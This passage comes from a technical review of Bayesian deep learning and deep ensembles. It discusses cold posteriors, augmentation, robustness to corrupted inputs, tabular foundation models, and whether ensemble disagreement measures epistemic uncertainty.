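Cooling the posterior improved results when the data were augmented and worsened them when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. This identifies augmentation as the cause of the benefit from cooling. But the best result in the table came from a cold posterior with augmentation, so practitioners who want the most accurate classifier still have a reason to cool.

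The film-review results need a different explanation. With its default settings, the same code reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, where Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. They also reported good results at T = 1 with larger batches, which make the gradients less noisy. Batch noise and finite steps make a sampler spread too widely, as in the earlier one-weight example, and cooling can compensate for that. A more accurate sampler therefore seems to have predicted better on this task.

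### Why augmentation and clean labels favour cooling

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out what a stochastic-gradient sampler targets when it sees a random version of each photograph at every step. If there are K possible versions, the average gradient is that of the distribution proportional to

p(w) ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), w)^(1/K)

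where tⱼ(xᵢ) is version j of photograph i. Each version counts as 1/K of an observation.

The effect depends on how strongly the network's predictions for the versions are correlated. If they were independent, the original photograph would have only 1/K of its proper weight, and a temperature of 1/K would restore it. If all the versions were identical, the K factors would multiply back to the ordinary likelihood, and a temperature of 1/K would count each photograph K times. Crops and flips of a real photograph lie between these cases. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated the first case with a Gaussian process whose augmented inputs were too far from the originals to be correlated with them. As K rose from 1 to 10, the model fit the original data less closely.

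They also argue that the usual likelihood allows for far more label noise than these datasets contain. In regression the modeller sets a noise variance, but a softmax classifier has no such setting. Suppose the prior is uniform over probability vectors for C classes. Observing class y once raises its expected probability to 2/(C + 1), which is 2/3 for two classes. For 100 classes it is about 2%, so the model would be only 2% confident in the label of an image it was trained on. At T = 0.01 the label counts as 100 observations, and the expected probability rises to 101/200, or about 50%. A real network's prior is not uniform over probability vectors, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

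People who trust the labels in CIFAR-10 are much more certain than that. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) had argued in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that asking someone to label the same clear photographs again would yield little new information, and that a colder posterior can reflect that belief better. They showed that for Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature gives a valid posterior under a modified prior. The same is true of the linear model with two weights. At T = 1/2 its posterior means stay at 0.5 and 0 while both variances halve, which is the exact posterior for a prior variance of 1/2 and a noise variance of 1/2. This equivalence does not carry over directly to classification.

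Wenzel and colleagues objected that a tempered softmax is not a proper likelihood, because its values no longer sum to one over the classes. At T = 1/2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82. Kapoor and colleagues reply that the missing 0.18 can belong to an extra class that never occurs in the data. For a 50/50 prediction the missing part is 0.5, so the tempered likelihood penalises uncertain predictions on training images. They prefer to interpret the tempered likelihood as counting each label as 1/T observations.

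They also built a model that needs no cooling. It keeps the ordinary likelihood and adds a term to the prior that favours networks that put nearly all their probability on one class for each training image, whichever class it is. They sampled from a Gaussian approximation to this model, which was more stable numerically. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the standard model needed T = 0.001 to reach its best accuracy. The new one had roughly the same accuracy at every temperature and was close to its best at T = 1. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) pursues the same idea. Somebody still has to choose the strength of the added term, which does much of what the temperature did, but the modeller gains an exact posterior that is worth approximating well.

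Sommer and Rügamer, who also credit Bachmann and colleagues (2022), attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood rather than to the posterior being the wrong target. Some findings still don't fit this explanation. Nabarro and colleagues (2021) built a valid likelihood for augmented data by averaging a network's outputs over the augmented versions of each photograph, but Kapoor and colleagues report that a cold posterior still predicted better. They also derived a valid likelihood of their own, which brought no significant benefit and was much harder to sample from.

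The best temperature is also colder than any single explanation suggests. Aitchison (2020) pointed out that if a dataset keeps only images on which H labellers agree, the likelihood is p(y|x) to the power H, equivalent to a temperature of 1/H. A temperature of 0.001 would therefore require a thousand labellers. The common augmentation recipe for CIFAR-10 shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction and may flip it, giving 162 versions and a temperature of at least 0.006. Confidence in the labels can justify a lower temperature, but nobody can calculate how much lower without tuning it on held-out data. Wilson and Izmailov argued that every real model is misspecified to some degree, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were exactly the best setting.

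### Changed inputs

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) made corrupted test images a standard benchmark for methods that estimate uncertainty, and deep ensembles and several approximate Bayesian methods did well on it. Izmailov and colleagues used the same set-up for the corrupted photographs in their comparison of approximate methods with HMC. The table lists the methods in order of their agreement with HMC on clean images.

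| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 78.2% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Cyclical, preconditioned | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On clean images, accuracy falls with each row down the table, so the methods closest to HMC were also the most accurate. This is partly automatic, because a method that often agrees with an accurate classifier must be fairly accurate itself. The top four methods also differ by no more than the variation between runs. On corrupted images, HMC had the lowest accuracy, slightly below a single network that it had beaten by 6 points on clean images. SGLD was the most accurate on corrupted images, and it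 agreed with HMC less often than the ensemble did.

Longer runs might change the HMC figure, because Sharma and colleagues found differences of up to 8 percentage points between the chains on some corruptions. But Izmailov and colleagues saw the same weakness in a small network trained on handwritten digits. When they added strong noise to the test images, an ordinary network classified nearly 60% of them correctly, while single HMC samples classified about 20% correctly.

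Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Suppose a pixel near the edge of the image is black, with value 0, in every training image of a digit. The network multiplies this pixel by a weight w, and the product is 0 whatever w is. The training data therefore carry no information about w, and its posterior is identical to its prior. Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks w to 0, because the training data have no effect on it.

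If a test image has noise in that pixel, the network trained with weight decay multiplies the noise by 0, while each posterior sample multiplies it by a random number. In a linear model, these random contributions cancel in the average because they are as often positive as negative. In the two-weight model, for example, the posterior mean of w₂ is 0, so the mean prediction does not depend on x₂.

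They do not cancel in a network with ReLU units. Suppose a hidden unit receives −1 from the digit itself, so that it is off, and that noise raises 100 border pixels from 0 to 0.5. With a prior variance of 0.2 for each weight, these pixels add a random amount with variance 100 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 5. Some posterior samples push the unit's input far above zero, but its output can never fall below zero, so its average output over the posterior is 0.48 instead of 0. The noise disturbs the other units in the layer in a similar way, and the later layers then receive activity that never occurred in training.

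Black pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the difference keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the two pixels differ, this random difference in weights affects the prediction. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same happens for every linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image, the relation has to hold within the patches. When the researchers added noise to handwritten digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the Bayesian average deteriorated while the ordinary network was barely affected. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

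The pattern of failures supports the explanation. Bayesian networks did worst on corruptions such as noise, which break relations between pixels, and were most competitive on shears, rotations and shifts, which largely preserve them. In the worst cases, on foggy and brightened digits, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of 10 networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

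A deep ensemble avoids the problem because weight decay has removed the unconstrained weights from every member. Without weight decay, these weights would keep their random starting values. Keeping them was an advantage in the exact linear calculations, where the ensemble without weight decay kept the right uncertainty about w₂ and the one with weight decay lost it. So uncertainty about what an unfamiliar pixel means can widen the spread of predictions, as epistemic uncertainty should, but also reduce accuracy when the pixel is irrelevant. The Bayesian average follows correctly from a prior under which a pixel at the edge matters as much as any other. People know that specks at the edge do not change a digit, but the prior does not include this fact.

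Cooling does not reliably help. In the small digit network, HMC at T = 0.001 was about as robust as ordinary training. In the broader comparison by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, a temperature of 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise, hurt on brightened and striped digits, and did not significantly improve results on average. Their new prior for the first layer worked better. Its covariance is a multiple of the training inputs' covariance plus a small constant, so the weights can vary little in directions in which the training images do not vary. Like the confident prior of Kapoor and colleagues, it depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. This prior made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, but they still did worse than a single network on low-contrast photographs, and a convolutional network on digits gained little.

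Izmailov and colleagues conclude that approximate methods may therefore do well on corrupted images partly because they are inaccurate. So a method that beat its rivals on corrupted images in the older benchmarks was not necessarily closer to the posterior.

### Adding structure around each ensemble member

Ensembles cover several modes of the posterior but represent each one as a single point, so approximating the posterior around each member ought to improve predictions. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, one dataset of film-review sentences and one of small molecules. For every combination of network and dataset, they trained 30 networks and formed ensembles of 2 to 20 from them. Around each member they fitted either SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or the same Laplace approximation with a learned transformation that allows non-Gaussian shapes. They also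 tested the mean of the SWAG distribution alone, which the table lists as averaged weights. The table gives each method's average rank by log predictive density, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Members | Plain | Averaged weights | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
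| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The added structure clearly improved a single network. With 10 or more members, however, the plain ensemble had the best average rank, and using the averaged weights alone worked better than also using their spread. Some of the Bayesian versions stayed slightly ahead, but only on the molecular data.

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The scores had stopped improving by 200 weight samples, so sampling error was not the cause. Weighting the members unequally did not help either, because the weights fitted to validation data were almost exactly equal. But shrinking the fitted distributions improved the score in nearly every case they tried on the two image datasets, so the spread that suited one network was too wide for an ensemble.

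The likely reason is that they tuned the spread for each member separately. Suppose three members each choose the right one of two classes 80% of the time, with independent errors, and each gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Every member is then perfectly calibrated. When all three agree, they are right 98% of the time, but their average probability is still 0.8. If each member instead gives its choice a probability of 0.95, its own log predictive density falls from −0.50 to −0.64, but the average's log predictive density rises from −0.41 to −0.32. Averaging already lowers confidence when members disagree, so each member should be more confident than it would be alone. Real members make correlated errors, which weakens the effect.

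Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found that choosing a plain ensemble's settings by the score of the whole ensemble generally matched or beat choosing them by the scores of single members, across image, graph, tabular and text data. The benefit was clearest for early stopping and for temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax and is unrelated to cold posteriors. Jordahn and colleagues suggest joint tuning as a next step for Bayesian ensembles, so their result is strongest against the common practice of tuning one network and copying its settings.

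They also tested detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The Bayesian versions kept a small lead there even in ensembles of 10 and 20, but this often came with a lower log predictive density on familiar data. SWAG also needs more memory because it stores up to 100 earlier weight settings for each member, and the same memory would hold a far larger plain ensemble.

### Why sampling studies report gains

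Studies that start a sampler from every ensemble member have reported more favourable results. Sommer and Rügamer collect several of these studies to argue for sampling.

| Model and data | Weights sampled | Baseline | Result: baseline → sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Log predictive density −0.30 → −0.26; accuracy 90% → 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log predictive density −0.99 → −0.77; accuracy 77% → 77% |
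| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | Log predictive density −0.56 → −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Ordinary training | Out-of-distribution score 0.80 → 0.95; loss on English text 4.20 → 4.40 |

Only the first two rows compare sampling with an ensemble. The baselines in the other two do not average the predictions of several networks, and an ordinary ensemble might have beaten them too. The vision transformer's accuracy did not change, so its gain is entirely in its probabilities. Tuning one joint temperature can sometimes improve a plain ensemble's probabilities, but the summary has no such baseline. The gap was also smaller in the stopping-rule experiment described earlier, where full sampling of a 22-million-parameter image model beat the plain ensemble by 0.15 rather than 0.22.

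These figures still conflict with those of Jordahn and colleagues, even though both include CIFAR-10. One difference is the approximation. Jordahn and colleagues fitted distributions around finished networks, in two of the three cases only over the last layer, whereas a sampler moves all the weights and leaves the training solution during its warm-up. The tuning also differs, because the prior and likelihood determine the width of a sampler's distribution, not a search for the setting that best suits one network.

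The amount of computation differs too. Jordahn and colleagues compared ensembles with the same number of members, up to 20, and used 200 predictions per input for the Bayesian ones. A sampler roughly doubles the training time and may need a thousand predictions per input. Sommer and Rügamer's summary doesn't list the ensemble sizes or the computation used for the image models, so we can't tell how a plain ensemble with the same resources would have done.

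They report one comparison with running times. On a small regression dataset of aerofoil noise, using networks with three 16-unit layers, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train. Ten chains predicted better than either. This is the most direct evidence that sampling can be the better use of a fixed amount of computing time, but the networks were thousands of times smaller than the image models.

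### Language models and low-rank adapters

The Llama 3 result in the table comes from Duffield and colleagues (2025), who sampled a small part of the model with stochastic-gradient HMC and kept the rest fixed. The sampled model was much better at recognising out-of-distribution text, with a score of 0.95 where 0.5 is chance, but its loss on English was 0.20 higher. If the loss is in natural-log units per token, the model gave the true next token about 18% less probability on average. Jordahn and colleagues also often found that their large ensembles improved detection but made ordinary prediction worse.

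Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter leaves a large weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over A and B only. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, that posterior covers 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sommer and Rügamer count adapters among the mid-sized problems on which researchers should test sampling, because adapters are practically relevant and still manageable.

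An adapter's weights are also redundant, because multiplying A by a constant and dividing B by it leaves their product unchanged, as does rotating the two in matching ways. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* analyses products of this form in a small linear network. A Gaussian prior favours factors of equal size, which settles the scaling, but it assigns the same density to every rotation. A sampler can therefore move through many settings of A and B that all make the same prediction.

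More importantly, the posterior covers only what fine-tuning could have learned differently. Another pretraining run might have given the fixed weights other values, and an adapter posterior leaves out the disagreement this would cause. If most of the useful disagreement comes from pretraining, even an exact posterior over the adapter would recover little of it.

### Tabular foundation models

Some evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which are small enough for researchers to pretrain repeatedly. Such a model learns from a huge number of synthetic tables, and can then predict missing labels in a new table in one pass, without further training. In October 2026, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* compared ways of averaging over the weights of one such model, TabICLv2, at four sizes from about 1.5 to 9 million parameters. It tested them on 30 real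 classification datasets. Because the synthetic data are practically unlimited, the ordinary posterior would collapse onto the best-fitting weights, so the researchers tempered it to keep some spread.

| Averaging method | Baseline | Gain in log predictive density, tables of 1,000 rows | Tables of 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 8 (4 for the largest size) | Its average member | 1.7% to 3.1% | 1.8% to 2.8% |
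| Variational learning with IVON, 64 draws | The same model without averaging | 0.2% to 2.5% | None |
| Sampling from every ensemble member | The deep ensemble | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

IVON nearly matched the ensemble's gain only for the smallest model, and its benefit shrank to 0.2% for the largest. A second sampler did not reliably improve on the ensemble despite an extensive search for good settings. Most of the useful variation therefore came from independent pretraining runs.

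The same sampler, used by overlapping research groups, improved on the ensemble's log predictive density by 13% and 22% for the ResNet-18 and vision transformer, but by less than half a percent for the tabular models. The amount of training data may explain much of this difference. The image models were trained on fixed and fairly small datasets, which leave a great deal undetermined around each solution, while the tabular models were trained on an almost endless supply of data. If so, it is better to add structure around each member when data are scarce for the size of the network, and to add more members when data are plentiful. A direct test would vary the size of the training set while keeping the model and sampler the same.

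The researchers also pretrained eight full-size models of 27.5 million parameters for classification and another eight for regression, each for 27.5% of the official number of steps. Each ensemble beat its average member on all of the benchmark's datasets for its task, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. On the benchmark's rating scale for classification, the ensemble scored 1552 and the official, fully trained model scored 1575, a difference within the margin of error. The members train independently, so they can train in parallel, and the whole ensemble took about 37% of the official model's wall-clock training time.

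## Tests of whether disagreement tracks missing knowledge

Good averaged predictions do not show that an ensemble's members disagree where they lack data. Testing the disagreement directly is harder, because nobody can look up how much information a model lacks about a given photograph. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher writes the process that generates the data, so the true answer is known at every input.

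### Simulations with a known answer

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025, revised 2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, start from the ways a trained network's predictions can differ from the truth. The variance of the prediction comes from limited training data and the random seed, which correspond to the resampling and seed parts that Jain and Bates measured. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all datasets and seeds. Weight decay and early stopping cause bias even when the architecture could represent the truth exactly, because they limit how closely the network fits the data. The process that generates the data may also change after training.

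If that process stays the same, the errors in a numerical prediction add up:

expected squared error of the predicted mean = bias² + variance across datasets + variance across seeds

The spread between ensemble members cannot measure bias, because bias is the error they share. In a deep ensemble, the spread also leaves out the variance across datasets.

The bias reappears as aleatoric uncertainty. A regression network in a deep ensemble outputs a mean f̂(x) and a variance σ̂²(x). For a given mean, the likelihood is highest when the variance equals the average squared error, so training pushes it towards

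σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

where f(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) the true noise variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every member is off by 0.5 in the same direction. Each member then estimates a noise variance of 0.26 instead of 0.01, and the disagreement between members is zero. A user would conclude that more data cannot help, although more data might remove the error.

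Jiménez and colleagues tested this on the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) with added noise of variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve swings up and down about seven and a half times, there is hardly any noise, and fewer than a fifth of the training points fall there. Beyond 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise grows. The uncertainty should therefore be mostly epistemic below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric above it. They drew 20 fresh training sets and trained 10 networks with different seeds on each. They used the variance across these 200 networks as the true variance of the training procedure, which a user with a single dataset cannot observe.

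On the left, the members of a deep ensemble made largely the same errors, estimated noise where there was almost none, and disagreed little. They disagreed less as the training set grew from 50 to 500 points, although their average prediction stayed wrong in the difficult region. The table gives the average variance between predictions for several methods.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
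|---|---|---|
| Reference (20 datasets, 10 seeds each) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| HMC, short run | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble recovered 17% of the reference variance with 100 points and 31% with 500. Its variance did not include its bias, which was larger. With 500 points, its average deviation from the true curve was 0.100, or 0.010 when squared, compared with a variance of 0.004.

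Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods fall below the reference, but by their own figures the Laplace approximation and HMC exceed it by factors of 29 to 103. The settings probably explain much of this. The HMC run had only 200 samples, 50 of which were discarded, and the Laplace approximation assumed a noise level of 2 when the true noise never exceeds 1. These two results are therefore poor evidence about the exact posterior, but they do undermine the advice to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. That advice fits the ensembles and dropout, but a badly tuned Bayesian method can overestimate this uncertainty.

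In the same study's plots, the ensemble's estimate is close to the seed part of the reference variance, and the seed part exceeds the data part at almost every input. The averages in the table are hard to reconcile with this, because an ensemble that recovered the whole seed part would then reach more than half of the reference variance. The plots also show that the seed and data parts are strongly correlated across inputs, so an ensemble that measures only one of them may still rank inputs in roughly the right order.

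A second experiment used real data on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with networks predicting the logarithm of trip duration. Jiménez and colleagues split the trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each, which imitates drawing fresh datasets. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was due to seeds. A deep ensemble trained on one such set estimated 0.0083, which is 64% of the total and 86% of the seed part, and it underestimated the total on at least 70% of the test trips. Training the members on resampled data, which should add the variance due to the data, gave 0.0082. Dropout gave 0.0106 and the Laplace approximation 0.0137. Laplace therefore came closest on average, but the average doesn't show whether the uncertainty is on the right trips.

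The ensemble's noise estimate on the taxi data was 0.1222, close to the reference of 0.1218. But the reference was the average noise estimate of five networks trained on all the trips, so an error common to both would not show up in the comparison. Neither experiment isolates a change in the process that generates the data.

### Calibrating the spread

Outside a simulation, only the outcomes are available. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a way to use them to test the spread in two-class problems. A model is epistemically calibrated if, for every second-order distribution it gives, the mean of that distribution equals the share of positive outcomes among all the inputs that receive it.

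This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs by the mean alone. Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 0.7 on two equally large groups of photographs. In one group, all the members predict 0.7 and 80% of the photographs show cats. In the other, the members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and 60% show cats. Across both groups, 70% of the photographs show cats, so the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it fails Hoarau's condition in each group.

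Hoarau also states the condition in terms of the variance. If φ is a prediction drawn at random from the second-order distribution, then calibration requires

E[(r − φ)²] = Var(φ)

In words, the variance between members should equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency. This looks like a test of whether the spread has the right size. But the left-hand side expands to

E[(r − φ)²] = (r − mean)² + Var(φ)

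so the variance cancels, and the calibration error is simply the squared gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency. Four members at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 pass the test if half the photographs in their group show cats. Four members at 0.5 pass it too. Moving the members further apart around the same mean would not change the error, provided the groups stayed the same.

The problem is that r is an average over many inputs. Suppose that for each of many photographs, half the members give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. If the spread is right, the true probability is near 0.9 for about half of these photographs and near 0.1 for the rest. If the spread is wrong, the true probability might be 0.5 for all of them. Either way, half the photographs turn out to be cats. Two independent labels per photograph would distinguish these cases, since the labels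 would match 82% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, but most datasets have one label per input.

Hoarau proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. For example, the right odds for a single bet are even for both the coin and the Swahili word. Epistemic calibration is a reasonable requirement for a model, but it does not measure whether the spread tracks missing knowledge.

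Hoarau estimated the error by clustering the test inputs into 100 bins according to the members' joint predictions and comparing the two sides of the variance condition in each bin. On an artificial two-class problem, the error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to about 0.007 with more than 50. For CIFAR-10, Hoarau compressed each photograph to 256 numbers and set ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "is this a cat?" The error was about 0.01 for both an ensemble of 10 small networks and a last-layer Laplace approximation, the same or slightly lower for dropout, and about 0.04 for the random forest.

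An error of 0.01 is a squared gap, so it corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1 between the predicted and observed frequency. Only a tenth of the photographs belong to the class in question, so always answering "no" is right 90% of the time, which is about the accuracy listed for the ensemble and the Laplace approximation. A model that gave every photograph a probability of 0.1 would have had an error of zero without learning anything. These results are therefore weak evidence about which method has the better spread.

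### Unfamiliar images

The most common test on real data is whether uncertainty is higher on out-of-distribution inputs. The score is again the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Izmailov and colleagues ran this test on their CIFAR-10 networks. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 other classes, HMC scored 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. When they were photographs of street numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853.

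Izmailov and colleagues measured uncertainty by the confidence of the averaged prediction. Like their agreement and total variation figures, these scores compare two averages and do not test the spread of individual predictions, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence that the posterior captures epistemic uncertainty.

A test of disagreement has to compare it with total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, on the same ensemble. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's experiments with plain ensembles, the result depended on the dataset. Disagreement detected unfamiliar images better than total uncertainty did after training on clothing images, but much worse after training on CIFAR-10. Jiménez and colleagues object to this kind of test in general because the score depends on the particular change in the inputs as well as on the quality of the epistemic estimate, so a method can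 do well for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether ensemble members disagree more on shifted images only because each member is less confident there. They used the variance split described earlier, in which an ensemble's total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. Ensembles disagree more on shifted images, but single networks are also less confident on those images, and less confident networks disagree more even on familiar ones. If disagreement carries information of its own, members should disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar image about which they are, on average, equally unsure.

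Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on new photographs of the same classes and on artificially corrupted ones. When the members' average uncertainty was equal, the variance between members was nearly the same on these images as on familiar ones, differing by about 1% in the main examples. Some ensembles' members disagreed noticeably more on certain corruptions, such as one architecture's on strong noise, but there was no consistent pattern.

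If, at every level of average member uncertainty, disagreement has the same distribution on shifted data as on data like the training set, then disagreement cannot improve a detector that already uses that average. This is an inference, because Abe and colleagues report no detection scores, and it applies only to the shifts they tested. Their main examples contain the same classes as the training data, whereas the detection tests above use images of other classes.

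They contrast the ensembles with a Gaussian process fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even among inputs with the same noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensembles because the Gaussian process's noise is a fixed function that does not depend on whether an input is familiar, while a classifier's members become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Controlling for member uncertainty therefore removes part of the signal. Running HMC on a classifier and applying the same control would be a better test.

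Abe and colleagues also compared two improvements in Brier score for each image, one from averaging the members of an ensemble and one from replacing a single network with a larger one. The first improvement equals the variance between the members. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a wider ResNet had the same average Brier score, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a new test set. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across the familiar images and 0.76 across the new ones, about what Abe and colleagues would expect from two equally good ensembles. This agrees with the theory of Dern and colleagues, in which ensemble variance reflects the effect of more capacity. Abe and colleagues see no reason other than convenience to prefer an ensemble to a larger network with the same performance. Their evidence is good for accuracy and calibration, but a single network gives no separate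 estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Are there two estimates or one?

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on ImageNet to see whether any gave one estimate that responds to aleatoric uncertainty and another that responds to epistemic uncertainty. None did, and the two estimates from one method were often strongly correlated, so they ranked images in much the same order.

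A correlation is not a failure in itself. Blurred photographs may be both ambiguous and rare in the training set, in which case both kinds of uncertainty ought to be high. But a softmax also produces a correlation on its own. With two classes, suppose that different seeds scatter the class score by the same standard deviation s on every image. For small s, the variance of the predicted probability p is approximately

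Var(p) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² s²

With s = 0.5, the variance across members is about 0.016 where p is 0.5 and 0.002 where p is 0.9. The members' uncertainty, p(1 − p), also falls, from 0.25 to 0.09. Disagreement is therefore highest where the members are unsure, even though the seed has the same effect everywhere. This may also be why Abe and colleagues found that disagreement added so little information once they controlled for member uncertainty.

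The correlation may also explain why epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty in the active-learning comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, since two scores that rank the candidates similarly will select mostly the same ones.

Deep ensembles have a further problem in active learning. New labels directly reduce the variance across datasets, but an ensemble measures the variance across seeds, which training more members would average away without any labels. An ensemble may still choose sensible examples, because the two variances were strongly correlated in the simulation of Jiménez and colleagues, but this depends on that correlation.

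### Changing the disagreement without changing the data

If disagreement reflected missing knowledge, it should not change when the data stay the same. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, adding a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised disagreement between the members. They tried four such terms at many strengths, and disagreement on test images rose and fell with the strength of the term.

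The effect on accuracy depended on network size. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, in line with the long tradition of making decision trees differ from each other. For large networks, it made 61% of the ensembles worse and did not significantly change another 29%. Penalising disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ones did about as well or better. An ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of ImageNet images correctly with ordinary training, 70.2% with a strong reward for disagreement and 71.4% with a mild penalty.

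Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the images on which the extra disagreement occurred. An ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the images on which the rewarded ensembles disagreed most. Large networks are confident and correct on the great majority of images, where any disagreement can only lower the probability of the right class. With numerical outputs, one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, and large regression ensembles did benefit from the reward.

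They studied prediction and did not test whether disagreement tracks missing knowledge. Still, two ensembles trained on the same data with different penalties would give a user different amounts of epistemic uncertainty. The added disagreement was also mostly on images that the ordinary ensemble already classified correctly, where disagreement should be low.

They also built more than a thousand ensembles from networks of different architectures. When the members were equally good, mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little. Choosing an ensemble by its test score therefore tends to produce one with a small spread.

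### Members that are ensembles themselves

Disagreement can also disappear when a large collection of trained networks is divided into groups and the average of each group is treated as one member. Andreas Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*.

Suppose that half of all training runs give a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and half give it 0.1. With single networks as ensemble members, the mutual information between the label and the choice of network is 0.53 bits. If each member is instead the average of two networks, a quarter of the members give 0.9, half give 0.5 and a quarter give 0.1, and the mutual information falls to 0.27 bits. With four networks in each member it is 0.13 bits, and it tends to zero as the groups grow, because every group average approaches 0.5. The training data and the averaged prediction stay the same throughout.

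The missing disagreement has moved inside the groups. Mutual information obeys a chain rule:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

With groups of four, 0.13 of the 0.53 bits lies between the groups and 0.40 within them. All 0.53 bits can still be computed from the individual predictions, but only 0.13 from the group averages. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on what counts as a member.

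Kirsch demonstrated the collapse on four noisy points from a sine curve, using 10 groups of 1 to 64 small networks each. Disagreement between groups shrank steadily as the groups grew, including in the gaps between the training points. Ensembles of random forests behaved the same way. Kirsch also trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, disagreement on street-number images fell, and so did the ability to detect them. This second test mixes two effects, because the number of groups shrinks as their size grows. The variance across two groups is noisy and on average only half the true variance, so detection would probably have worsened somewhat even without the collapse.

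### Does the same thing happen inside wide networks?

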